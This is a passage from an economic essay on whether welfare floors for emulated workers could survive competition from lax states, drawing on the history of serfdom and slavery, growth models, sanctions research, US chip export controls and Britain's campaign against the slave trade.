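The gap between an emulation's wage and its running cost can persist even without a welfare floor. Hanson suggested in 1994 that families of copies might charge well above the cost of running one more worker, to recover what they had spent on training. If an emulated surgeon costs 10 to run and charges another 15 to repay her training, a thief who steals a copy of her saves 15. The gap would also be wide during the first months of copying, before wages had fallen. The futurist Giulio Prisco points out in a comment on the debate that a few people would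 torture emulations for fun, whatever their wages.

### Serfs and slaves

Hanson takes his historical evidence from a 2006 column by the economist Paul Krugman. Krugman says that by 1300 Europe was so crowded that free labour cost little more than a worker's keep, and serfdom had withered away "from lack of interest". In sixteenth-century Russia, by contrast, gunpowder had made the steppe nomads less dangerous and landowners could settle rich new land, but there were too few peasants to work it. Competition for workers would have raised wages, so the ruling class tied the peasants to the land.

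Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) traces this theory to the economist Evsey Domar, who proposed in 1970 that serfdom was a response to plentiful land and scarce labour. American slavery fits the idea that owners profit from the gap between what workers produce and what they cost to keep. According to the website Econlib, an owner's yearly return on a slave was the slave's output minus the cost of subsistence, upkeep and management, and buyers bid up prices until this return was about 8 to 10 per cent of the price. At 9 per cent, a slave who yielded 90 a year indefinitely after these costs would sell for 1,000, and one who yielded nothing after them would be worthless to a buyer.

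But a large gap doesn't always produce serfs. The mid-fourteenth-century plague made labour scarce across Western Europe, yet landlords there did not restore serfdom. Angry Bear's *The Brute Economics of Slavery* (2012) notes that Domar had no clear explanation for this, and guesses that people no longer accepted serfdom and that the growth of towns may have helped. Work on Russia from Moscow's New Economic School suggests why towns might matter. Growing demand for grain led landlords to tighten control over peasants, but coercion became less profitable where peasants had somewhere better to go. A stolen emulation on a secret computer has nowhere to go, so in this respect it is worse off than a serf.

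A small gap doesn't always prevent slavery, either. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, a literature review written in response to Caplan, put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected the second figure in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, noting that the share ranged from at least 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. The Roman figure is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument, because Rome had millions of slaves even though, by his own account, nearly everyone in the ancient world lived near subsistence.

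The Russian state also helped landlords hold their peasants, whereas someone who enslaved emulations in a state that protected them would have to hide from the law. The history supports Hanson's claim that a gap creates a motive for slavery, but it is much weaker evidence about whether slavery would follow where the state was trying to prevent it.

### Taxing copies

Hanson wrote in 1994 that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians should tax emulations and their copies rather than forbid copying. The money would go to those who would otherwise lose out, chiefly humans whose wages had collapsed. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without emulations.

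This would do little for the emulations. Suppose the state taxes each lawyer 5 a month. Copying then stops when the wage reaches 15, which leaves 6,667 lawyers with 10 each after tax. The tax raises about 33,000. In a footnote, Hanson concedes that such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich, if one counts each copy separately. He told Hughes that it isn't obvious how to count. A million copies of one person who earn 10 each are individually poor but have a family income of 10 million.

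A refund from the state would raise the emulations' incomes only if new copies didn't qualify for it. If every copy received an equal share, each would pay 5 and get 5 back, so copying would continue until there were 10,000 lawyers at a wage of 10. The tax would also encourage evasion, since hiding a copy would save its owner 5 a month.

### Protecting treatment instead of pay

Hanson observes in his review of slavery that control over a person's pain, actions and income are three separate rights. A law could therefore forbid anyone to torture an emulation without setting its wage. How much evasion such a law would encourage depends on what it would cost employers to comply. The table compares some of the protections discussed so far, for work that costs 10 without a floor.

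| Protection | Legal cost of the work | Saved by using a hidden copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on torture, if pain doesn't raise output | 10 | 0 |
| Slow retirement for every copy | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 per cent of running time free of work | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Sixteen hours' rest for every eight worked | 30 | 20 |
| Legal wage of ten times the running cost | 100 | 90 |

The third row is Hughes's proposal. Guaranteed rest works much like a pay floor, because somebody has to pay for hardware while the emulation isn't working. A ban on torture is different. If, as Hanson's own view of motivation implies, pain doesn't make skilled workers more productive, employers lose nothing by giving it up. If Caplan is right and pain raises output by, say, a fifth, a hidden, tortured copy would produce 12 at a cost of 10. That gap of 2 is a reason to break the law, but a much weaker one than a gap of 90.

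A ban on torture would protect emulations from the worst of what Caplan predicts, but not from the constant work Bostrom describes.

### What a worldwide floor would change

If no state imposes a pay floor, lax states have nothing to undercut, so no treaty or singleton is needed to enforce one. Hanson nevertheless agrees with part of Bostrom's case. He told Hughes that anyone who wanted to hold wages far above cost would have to prevent "free wage zones", and that this would require global governance. Hughes, who had disputed nearly everything else, agreed, but they differed on whether the result would be worth it.

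A worldwide pay floor would also make hidden copies more profitable. While some states remain lax, clients can legally buy cheap contracts there unless a border charge or ban stops them. This competition pushes the price of a contract down towards 10, so a criminal who runs hidden lawyers has to charge about the same and earns little. Once every state enforces a wage of 100, no legal seller can charge less than that, and the criminal can keep almost all of the 90 difference wherever he is.

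States that rejected a pay floor would still have some reasons to cooperate. Hanson warned in 1994 against treating emulations as property. A government that banned enslaving them would need help from other governments whenever a thief sent a stolen copy abroad. It would also need help to enforce a copy tax, because employers could move their emulations to a state without one.

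## How fast lax economies would outgrow protecting ones

A welfare floor might lower a state's output once but let it keep growing as fast as its rivals, which economists call a level effect. Or it might slow the state's growth, so that it falls further behind every year, which they call a growth effect. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is much stronger if floors have growth effects, because a state that stayed only slightly smaller than its rivals would have little reason to give up its floor.

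### Who pays for the floor

Suppose an economy's capital consists of computers, power stations and factories, and it can build more of all of them from its own output. Then

growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose also that capital produces ten times its own value in a year and wears out in about a year, so depreciation is 1, and that owners invest 60 per cent of output. The growth rate is then 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles about every seven weeks.

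If a floor takes 5 per cent of output away from investment, the growth rate falls from 5 to 4.5 a year and the economy doubles every eight weeks. A lax economy's growth rate is 0.5 a year higher, so its size relative to the protecting economy doubles every 1.4 years. A lax bloc that starts with 20 per cent of world output is a quarter the size of the protecting bloc, so it needs two of these doublings, or about 2.8 years, to catch up.

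The result depends heavily on whose spending pays for the floor.

| Where the 5 per cent comes from | Protecting bloc's growth | Time until parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment only | 4.5 | 2.8 years |
| Investment and owners' consumption, in proportion | 4.7 | 4.6 years |
| Owners' consumption only | 5 | Never |

In the last row, owners cut their own spending from 40 to 35 per cent of output, so the floor has no effect on growth. Strategy-stealing with a floor in place relies on owners making this cut.

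A more generous floor would cost more than 5 per cent. If all capital were hardware for emulations, slow retirement would raise its cost by 13 per cent and cut growth to 4.3, so the lax bloc would catch up in two years. Sixteen hours' rest for every eight worked would triple the hardware cost and cut growth to 1, so the lax bloc would catch up in about four months. As with an income guarantee, the cost stays at a fixed percentage only if the state limits copying.

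### Doubling every month

Hanson expects even faster growth than in this example. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that an emulation economy could double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years today, because it would no longer have to wait for humans to grow up.

He bases this partly on history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The change to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the change to industry about 60 times. After another such change, he writes, the economy would double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

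An earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), gives shorter doubling times. It fits two models to estimates of world output since two million BC. Hanson's preferred model gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but gives anything from 18 days to four years. Monthly doubling is therefore worth considering, but there have been too few past transitions to forecast it reliably.

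In his summary on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will stop the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. He doesn't say which bottleneck would limit growth first. One commenter replied that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a site with a network connection, and that the supply of these could plausibly double every month.

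Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the institute Forethought, estimate the speed of growth from how long factories would take to build copies of themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, finds that US manufacturing produces output worth about half its capital each year, a twentieth of what the example above assumed. They think fully automated factories, running day and night under capable AI, might at first double the number of robots in about a year. Experience would then make robots cheaper to build, and growth might double in speed after every one to five doublings in their number. They suggest the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

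The next table applies the same floor at each of these speeds. It assumes that owners still invest 60 per cent of output, that the floor takes 5 per cent of output from investment, and that depreciation is a tenth of output per unit of capital.

| Basis for the growth rate | Lax economy doubles every | Lax bloc reaches parity after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US manufacturing today | 2.8 years | 55 years |
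| First self-building robots | 1 year | 20 years |
| Worked example | 7 weeks | 2.8 years |
| Hanson's estimate | 1 month | 20 months |

In every row, the lax economy must double 20 times to catch up, growing to about a million times its original size. Faster growth shortens the time this takes but doesn't change the number of doublings.

According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks the emulation era may last only a year or two before another kind of economy replaces it. If output doubled monthly, the lax bloc would produce about 36 per cent of world output after one year and overtake the protecting bloc during the second year.

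### When the loss stops growing

These calculations assume that doubling capital always doubles output. Economists call this the AK model, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes it as notorious for depending on a "knife edge". The extra growth from investment eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital, and growth accelerates without limit if output rises more than in proportion.

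Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to the power α. The AK model is the case where α is exactly 1. If α is below 1, cutting investment from 60 to 55 per cent of output has only a level effect in the long run. A protecting economy with the same technology and labour as a lax one ends up at a fixed fraction of its size:

relative size = (0.55 ÷ 0.60)^(α ÷ (1 − α))

That fraction is 92 per cent if α is 0.5, 46 per cent if α is 0.9 and 0.02 per cent if α is 0.99. So a level effect can still be very large if returns diminish slowly enough, although it would take many doublings to appear in full.

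Hanson's own formal model has diminishing returns too. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, supposes that machines able to do human work cost no more than other computers, that computer prices halve every two years, and that other technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Under steady growth, output then grows at

(technology growth + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

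In the model, the combined weight of labour and computers in production (γ) is 0.27, and the weight of other capital (β) is 0.5. Computer prices fall at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year, so with machine intelligence output grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. Without machine intelligence, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Raising the weights by a fifth reduces the 18-month doubling time to less than six months.

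The formula doesn't include the investment share. Two states with the same technology and computer prices would therefore grow equally fast in the long run, even if only one had a floor. Hanson doesn't model a floor, but his equations imply how much output would be lost. If slow retirement raised the cost of emulated labour by 13 per cent, output would be about 12 per cent lower, which would put the protecting state three and a half months behind. If a floor tripled the cost, output would be 70 per cent lower and the state would be just over two and a half years behind.

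Hanson chose conservative assumptions for the model. His paper also cites a highly uncertain historical projection that the world economy would begin to double every one to two years around 2025, which hasn't happened.

In a variant of the model, technology improves with production experience, and machines need to take over only a little human work before growth accelerates without limit. If each state learned only from its own production, a smaller state would learn more slowly, so a one-time loss of output would also slow later growth.

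### Accelerating growth favours the largest bloc

Davidson works out what accelerating growth would mean for competition between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts with countries that neither trade nor copy each other's technology, and whose growth rates rise in proportion to their output. A country that starts with output Y₀ then has

output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

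where k is the same for every country. A larger Y₀ makes the denominator shrink faster, so the largest country grows fastest.

In his example, one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's 3 per cent growth. It stays 14 years ahead as growth in both countries accelerates along the same path. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

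The same thing could happen to a state that adopts a floor. If its output falls by 5 per cent while economies are growing at 45 per cent a year, it is about six weeks behind a lax economy. If both economies later double every week, a six-week lag would leave the lax one about 60 times as large.

Davidson argues that if countries trade freely, their growth depends on the output of the whole trading bloc, so a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. He estimates that the United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and that the United States and its main allies together produce slightly over half.

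This could help a coalition of protecting states. If growth is proportional to a bloc's output and a floor reduces that growth by a tenth, a coalition with 80 per cent of world output would grow 3.6 times as fast as a lax bloc with 20 per cent. The lax bloc would fall behind, whereas in the AK model it caught up in 2.8 years. The coalition would pull ahead as long as it started with more than about 53 per cent of world output.

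A sudden break in trade would hurt even the larger side, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines all countries temporarily losing two-thirds of their output, which a leading country might accept if its economy doubled every few weeks.

### Britain and the spread of technology

Davidson is more convinced by the objection that lagging countries can copy technology the leader worked hard to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would make that effort by default, since its companies would compete to sell AI services to foreign factories. He calls all these conclusions tentative.

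Copying limits how far a state falls behind, but the limit depends on how fast economies grow. Suppose a protecting state received every new technique six months late, and this delayed its whole economy by six months. The leader's economy would be about 20 per cent larger if economies grew 45 per cent a year, and 64 times as large if they doubled every month.

A reader in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects rivals to gain little from copying machines designed by superintelligent AI, because the machines might be too hard to understand or obsolete by the time anyone had copied them. Davidson replies that other countries would have powerful AI too. A lax state that kept its best software secret could turn even a small lead in growth into a technological lead.

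Davidson uses Britain as a precedent for a country rapidly increasing its share of world output. He writes in his main text that the share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, but in a footnote he gives the period as 1500 to 1900, when it went from 1 to 8 per cent. Over those four centuries, Britain outgrew the rest of the world by only about half a percentage point a year. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at about 5 per cent in 1820, so much of the increase came before steam power had spread widely. These figures are uncertain. Broadberry notes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures for the years before 1870 contain a lot of "guesstimation".

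Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but the restrictions didn't always work. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States, where he helped build spinning machines from memory. Other countries caught up, and Britain now produces about 3 per cent of world output. But they had more than a century to catch up, and an emulation economy might double more times in a year than Britain's did in that century.

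In response to Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that a country can be outgrown without being conquered. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear deterrence keeps the United States from dominating either. Davidson replied that a country that far ahead economically might eventually gain the technology to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

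### Slave and free economies

The slave and free states of the United States are a closer comparison because they shared a currency and a national market. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that income per person, with slaves included in the population, grew slightly faster in the South than in the North between 1840 and 1860. The economic historian Gavin Wright attributed much of the South's success to booming world demand for cotton, which would not have lasted.

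Even so, the South didn't outgrow the North in total. The two regions had nearly equal populations in 1790, but by 1860 the North had about 1.8 times as many people, partly because most immigrants settled there. A lax emulation state wouldn't have the South's difficulty attracting workers, because it could copy the ones it had.

Russian history suggests that freeing workers can raise output. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2018 that abolishing serfdom in 1861 substantially increased agricultural productivity and industrial output, and improved peasants' nutrition.

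If well-treated emulations also worked better, a protecting state could recover some of the growth it lost to its floor. In the worked example, with investment at 55 per cent of output, it would need about 9 per cent more output per unit of capital to match the lax economy's growth. But lax employers could gain the same advantage by treating their own emulations better. Hanson expects competition to preserve any rest that raises output enough to make up for the lost working time, so a legal floor would help only where employers misjudged what made emulations productive or where someone else got the benefit. For instance, an emulation free to change employers might spread useful ideas between firms, which would help the economy but not the firm she left.

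### Investors who leave

A floor paid for entirely by owners doesn't slow growth as long as they keep investing at home. If they can earn more where there is no floor, some will invest there instead.

Suppose the protecting bloc's owners pay for the whole floor from their own consumption but send a tenth of their new investment to the lax bloc. The protecting bloc then invests 54 per cent of its output at home and grows at 4.4 a year. Because the lax bloc is only a quarter as large, this money raises its investment from 60 to 84 per cent of its output and its growth to 7.4. The difference in growth rates narrows as the lax bloc grows, but the two blocs reach parity after a little over nine months, compared with 2.8 years when the floor itself reduced investment and nobody moved any money.

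The protecting bloc's owners would still own what they had built abroad and could bring the profits home, so their states need not become poorer. But the emulations working abroad would have no floor, and the lax government might seize the equipment. Because of the anticipation effect, governments might also weaken their floors as soon as they expected investors to leave.

Diminishing returns would limit the outflow, since each additional computer in the lax bloc would earn less than the one before. Moving equipment might also be expensive. According to IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects fast growth to discourage long-distance transport. If output doubled every month and interest rates kept pace, a computer that spent a month at sea would have to earn twice as much on arrival to justify the delay. Investors could avoid shipping computers by paying for factories in the lax bloc that used local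 materials.

### Energy, land and space

The lax bloc in the earlier table must double 20 times to catch up, which is roughly million-fold growth. No economy on Earth could grow that much without using energy far more efficiently. The sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, which allows about 13 doublings at present efficiency.

If each bloc could increase its output 9,000-fold on its own territory, the lax bloc in the worked example would reach its limit after about 1.8 years and the protecting bloc about ten weeks later. From then on, their relative sizes would depend on how much energy each could collect rather than how fast each had grown. A protecting state with plenty of land could eventually maintain its floor without shrinking further relative to the lax bloc.

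Unclaimed resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest could be vastly richer than one confined to the planet. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output would get about 60 per cent of these resources or nearly all of them. If the first country to arrive could keep everything, even a ten-week delay might be decisive.

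### Measurements that would settle the question

Economists could already measure some of what determines the gap. They could calculate how long a data centre and its power supply take to earn the cost of building another, including the cost of the factories that make the chips. If this takes years, protecting states with a floor that costs 5 per cent of output have decades to respond. Economists could also measure how long new AI techniques take to spread between countries and compare that with the time an economy takes to double.

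The effect of extra capital would be harder to estimate. Economists would need to know how much output rises when computers, power and factories all double while technology stays the same. The difference between α = 0.9 and α = 0.99 would be small in any one year's data, but it determines whether the protecting state's economy ends up about half the size of the lax state's or a tiny fraction of it.

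Once a state introduced a floor, researchers could compare its investment with that of similar states without one. They would have to separate money that went to emulations from money that went abroad, because capital flight could widen the gap between the states much faster than the floor's direct cost would.

The effect of good treatment would be unusually easy to test with emulations. An employer could start two groups from the same saved copy, give one regular rest, work the other continuously, and compare their output after a month. Both groups would begin with identical skills, memories and motives, which is impossible with human workers. A month might be too short to show slower effects on learning and invention, so the employer would also need to run much longer tests, and a state that protected emulations might forbid working the second group continuously.

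## Whether outside pressure can bind a fast-growing defector

A lax state will give in to outside pressure only if refusing costs it more than complying. When a coalition threatens to shut the state out of its markets, the state compares the trade it would lose with the money it saves by having no welfare floor. Regions in Nordhaus's model made a similar comparison before joining his club, but none was outgrowing the club. A lax state that grows faster than the coalition gets harder to pressure every month.

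### When exclusion costs more than laxness saves

Suppose the share of its output that a lax state sells to the coalition is a quarter of the coalition's share of the world economy. If the coalition produces 80 per cent of world output, the state sells it 20 per cent of its own. Suppose too that exclusion destroys 30 per cent of the value of those exports, because the state can sell the work elsewhere for less or use it at home. Then

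loss from exclusion = 0.25 × coalition's share of world output × 0.30

If laxness saves the state 5 per cent of its output, it complies when the loss is larger than that. The last column of the table shows when each row applies in the earlier example, in which a lax bloc starts with 20 per cent of world output and reaches parity after 2.8 years.

| Coalition's share of world output | Loss from exclusion | Lax state's choice | Years elapsed |
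| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 6% | Complies | 0 |
| 67% | 5% | Indifferent | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.75% | Defects | 2.8 |

The coalition has 1.4 years to act. A defector's loss from exclusion can never exceed 7.5 per cent, even if everyone else in the world joins the coalition, so exclusion can't enforce a floor that costs more than that. If all capital were hardware for emulations, slow retirement would cost about 12 per cent of output, which is above that limit.

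These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 30 per cent figure. If the state could find hardly any other buyers and exclusion destroyed 60 per cent of the exports' value, a coalition with just over a third of world output would be enough.

The comparison also assumes that the government considers only present gains and losses. At the start, defying the coalition costs the state a net 1 per cent of output. If its owners pay for this out of their own consumption, the state keeps growing at full speed, and after 1.4 years defiance brings a net gain. By then its economy is about a thousand times larger, so the later gains far exceed the early losses. A government that looked two years ahead might well keep defying the coalition.

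Exclusion has more effect if the losses come out of investment. The lax bloc's growth then falls from 5 to 4.4 a year, while the coalition's falls from 4.5 to 4.35 because it loses some trade too. The lax bloc still catches up, but in nearly eight years instead of 2.8. If the coalition had started with more than five-sixths of world output, the lax bloc would have fallen behind. A coalition might therefore keep up the exclusion even after giving up hope of changing the lax state's laws.

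The coalition's threat could also get stronger over time, because in Davidson's model of accelerating growth, a coalition with 80 per cent of world output pulls further ahead.

### What sanctions have achieved

Governments have often tried to change one another's behaviour by cutting off trade. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) analysed 174 cases from the twentieth century. In a 2014 essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Hufbauer extended the count to 224 episodes and put the success rate at about a third.

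He admits that his standards are tolerant. In the 1990 edition, each case got a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more, so a partly successful outcome to which sanctions contributed modestly would count.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes among that edition's 115 cases and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to force, including Hyderabad, which the Indian army conquered in four days in 1948. In eight others the target made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary commercial disputes, and three were impossible to determine. Three of the five he accepted concerned small matters, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners.

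Hufbauer credits the threat of sanctions with stopping Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, but Pape counts the case as a failure because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then carried on. A lax state could likewise make a promise about emulations and then break it.

Pape and Hufbauer also disagree about whether greater economic loss makes a target more likely to comply, an assumption of the formula above. Pape found no statistically significant link between the two. Iraq held out for over five years after sanctions removed 48 per cent of its national product, eight times the loss in the first row of the table. Hufbauer agrees that the link is weak in general. But among sanctions with ambitious aims, he found that the successful ones cost their targets nearly ten times as much as the failed ones.

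Pape attributes the failures partly to nationalism, which makes people endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners. Governments can also find substitutes, or shift the hardship onto people without power. In Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell under sanctions while white people's living standards rose. A lax state's emulations would have no spare income to lose, but their owners could save money by switching them off.

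None of this is a good base rate for a welfare floor, though. Pape separates sanctions, which aim to change a government's political behaviour, from trade wars, in which each side does whatever makes it richer. He leaves trade wars out of his count and says economic pressure can be useful in them. A government that refuses a floor because cheap emulations are profitable is in something close to a trade war, so the formula should describe it fairly well. If it saw the floor as an insult to its sovereignty, or as foreign superstition about software, Pape's cases would be a better guide.

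Judging by Hufbauer's figures, outside pressure would probably work best on lax states that are democracies or are friendly to the coalition. Sanctions succeeded in 47 per cent of episodes against democracies and 27 per cent against autocracies, and in 46 per cent against friendly countries and 18 per cent against hostile ones.

Speed is a bigger problem, because the successful sanctions in Hufbauer's data took 4.4 years on average. Pape's average is 14 months, based on eight cases that include three he couldn't classify. The coalition in the table has about 17 months, so it would run out of time on Hufbauer's average and only just succeed on Pape's. If economies doubled every month, it would have ten months, which is too short on either figure. At the growth rate of the first self-building robots, it would have ten years, which is enough on both. Governments run by fast emulations might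 decide sooner than human ones, but their speed would also help them evade the sanctions.

Hufbauer advises imposing the full penalty at once, since gradual pressure gives the target time to adjust and rally its people. He also warns that adding members to a coalition can weaken it, because they bargain for milder measures. If a coalition with 80 per cent of world output weakened its exclusion so that the measure destroyed only 20 per cent of the exports' value, the lax state would lose 4 per cent and refuse.

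A smaller coalition can sometimes force outsiders to take part. One reply to Hufbauer in the same issue of Cato Unbound describes how the United States made European and Asian companies choose between doing business in Iran and using American financial markets. Many left Iran. Suppose a coalition has 50 per cent of world output, the lax state 20 per cent and neutral countries 30 per cent. Alone, the coalition can impose a loss of only 3.75 per cent on the lax state. If it makes neutral firms choose between the two markets and they all choose the coalition's, the loss rises to 6 per cent.

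Sanctions can fail when the target cares more about its aim than about the cost, as the sanctions on Russia show. Hufbauer called the 2014 measures over Crimea a "marginal failure", and took some comfort that Putin had not gone after the whole of Ukraine. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Much broader sanctions followed, but over the next three years Russia did not withdraw, and it sold far more of its oil to China and India. Russia was fighting for territory, however, and a lax state might care much less about its labour law.

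### Cutting off the chips

A coalition that made the world's advanced chips could refuse to sell them to a lax state. This would hurt the state much more than losing its customers, because emulations can't multiply without computers to run on.

In the earlier growth example, owners add capital six times as fast as it wears out. Suppose that all the lax state's capital is computers and that it buys them all from the coalition. If the coalition stops selling, half of those computers will wear out in about eight months, while the coalition's own economy doubles every eight weeks. Blocking just one computer in twelve would cut the lax state's growth rate from 5 to 4.5 per year, the same as the coalition's. This calculation overstates the coalition's power, because a real state would also have power stations and factories, and would start making its own chips.

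The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Its aim is to hold back a military rival rather than change Chinese law, so Pape would call this a strategic embargo. It is still the closest thing to a test of whether restricting chips gives one country leverage over another.

Much of the US government's work on chip export controls has been closing loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) reports that the government widened the first rules after a year. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report that in May 2026 it clarified that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Chinese companies could still rent servers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore without importing chips. A rule announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop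 this, and Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* notes that it came amid new doubts about whether leading Chinese developers had already obtained restricted chips. Smuggling is another way around the controls, and Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that intermediaries sent China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips.

The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The US government may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which would extend the pressure to third parties, as Washington did over Iran.

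An embargo on a lax state would need a similar rule, or employers there could run their overworked copies on machines rented in another country. A threshold of 750 chips would be strict enough at present. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 750 chips cost $2,250 an hour, about a ninth of the lowest estimate in the 2026 forum memo for running one emulation on today's hardware. But better software, or running emulations very slowly, could let many emulations fit under the same limit.

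The American controls have also changed direction repeatedly. The government stopped AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of its H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In May 2025, the government told officials not to enforce a wider rule due to take effect that week, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling the more powerful H200 to China with case-by-case review.

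China also had leverage, which explains at least one American retreat. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. It suspended that rule in November, after talks in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). China threatened countermeasures again after the November 2026 rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

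A coalition shouldn't count on a chip embargo unless the lax state has nothing the coalition badly needs. The coalition would also have to resist pressure from its own chipmakers, who would lose a customer whose orders doubled every few weeks. And the embargo would give the lax state a strong reason to build its own chip factories. Once it had a few, its fast-growing economy could soon build as many as it needed.

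Selling chips on conditions might work better than refusing to sell them. The coalition could build tamper-resistant records of running time into the chips, and supply replacements only to employers whose records were in order. Since half the machines in the example wear out within about eight months, employers would soon need replacements. This would solve part of the inspection problem that weakens treaties and import bans.

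### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Pape's 18 reclassified cases suggest that trade pressure may fail where force succeeds. The best-documented example of a state using force to help mistreated foreign workers is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

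When Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, Britain carried about half the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and its colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow, but over the next 35 years sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while output in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. By 1850 Britain's share of world production had fallen to 15 per cent, so in this one industry, rivals with laxer rules had outgrown the state that adopted protections.

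Britain first tried treaties. Between 1808 and 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the slave trade, but none accepted terms that would have worked. Britain wanted a mutual right to search ships, joint courts, and the power to condemn ships that were equipped to carry slaves but had none aboard. Without these terms, a slave trader could escape a British patrol by flying another country's flag, much as a Chinese company might buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850.

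Britain then turned to coercion. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and by 1842 Portugal had signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament passed a similar law against Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, and within months Brazil began acting against the trade. Cuba, under British pressure, banned slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

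The patrols alone achieved much less. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, while slavers shipped roughly two million between 1811 and 1850. The big change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed its law against the trade.

Force and treaties were also less separate than this suggests. No treaty had succeeded without force, but Britain used treaties as well as force. It coerced Portugal into signing one that worked, and *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the whole campaign as producing one of the first international treaty regimes, backed by military force.

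Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and that 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. Patrols, courts and diplomacy accounted for only about 0.05 per cent of national income. Nearly all the rest came from lost business and higher sugar prices, so Britain spent far less on enforcing the ban on others than it lost by keeping the ban while others didn't.

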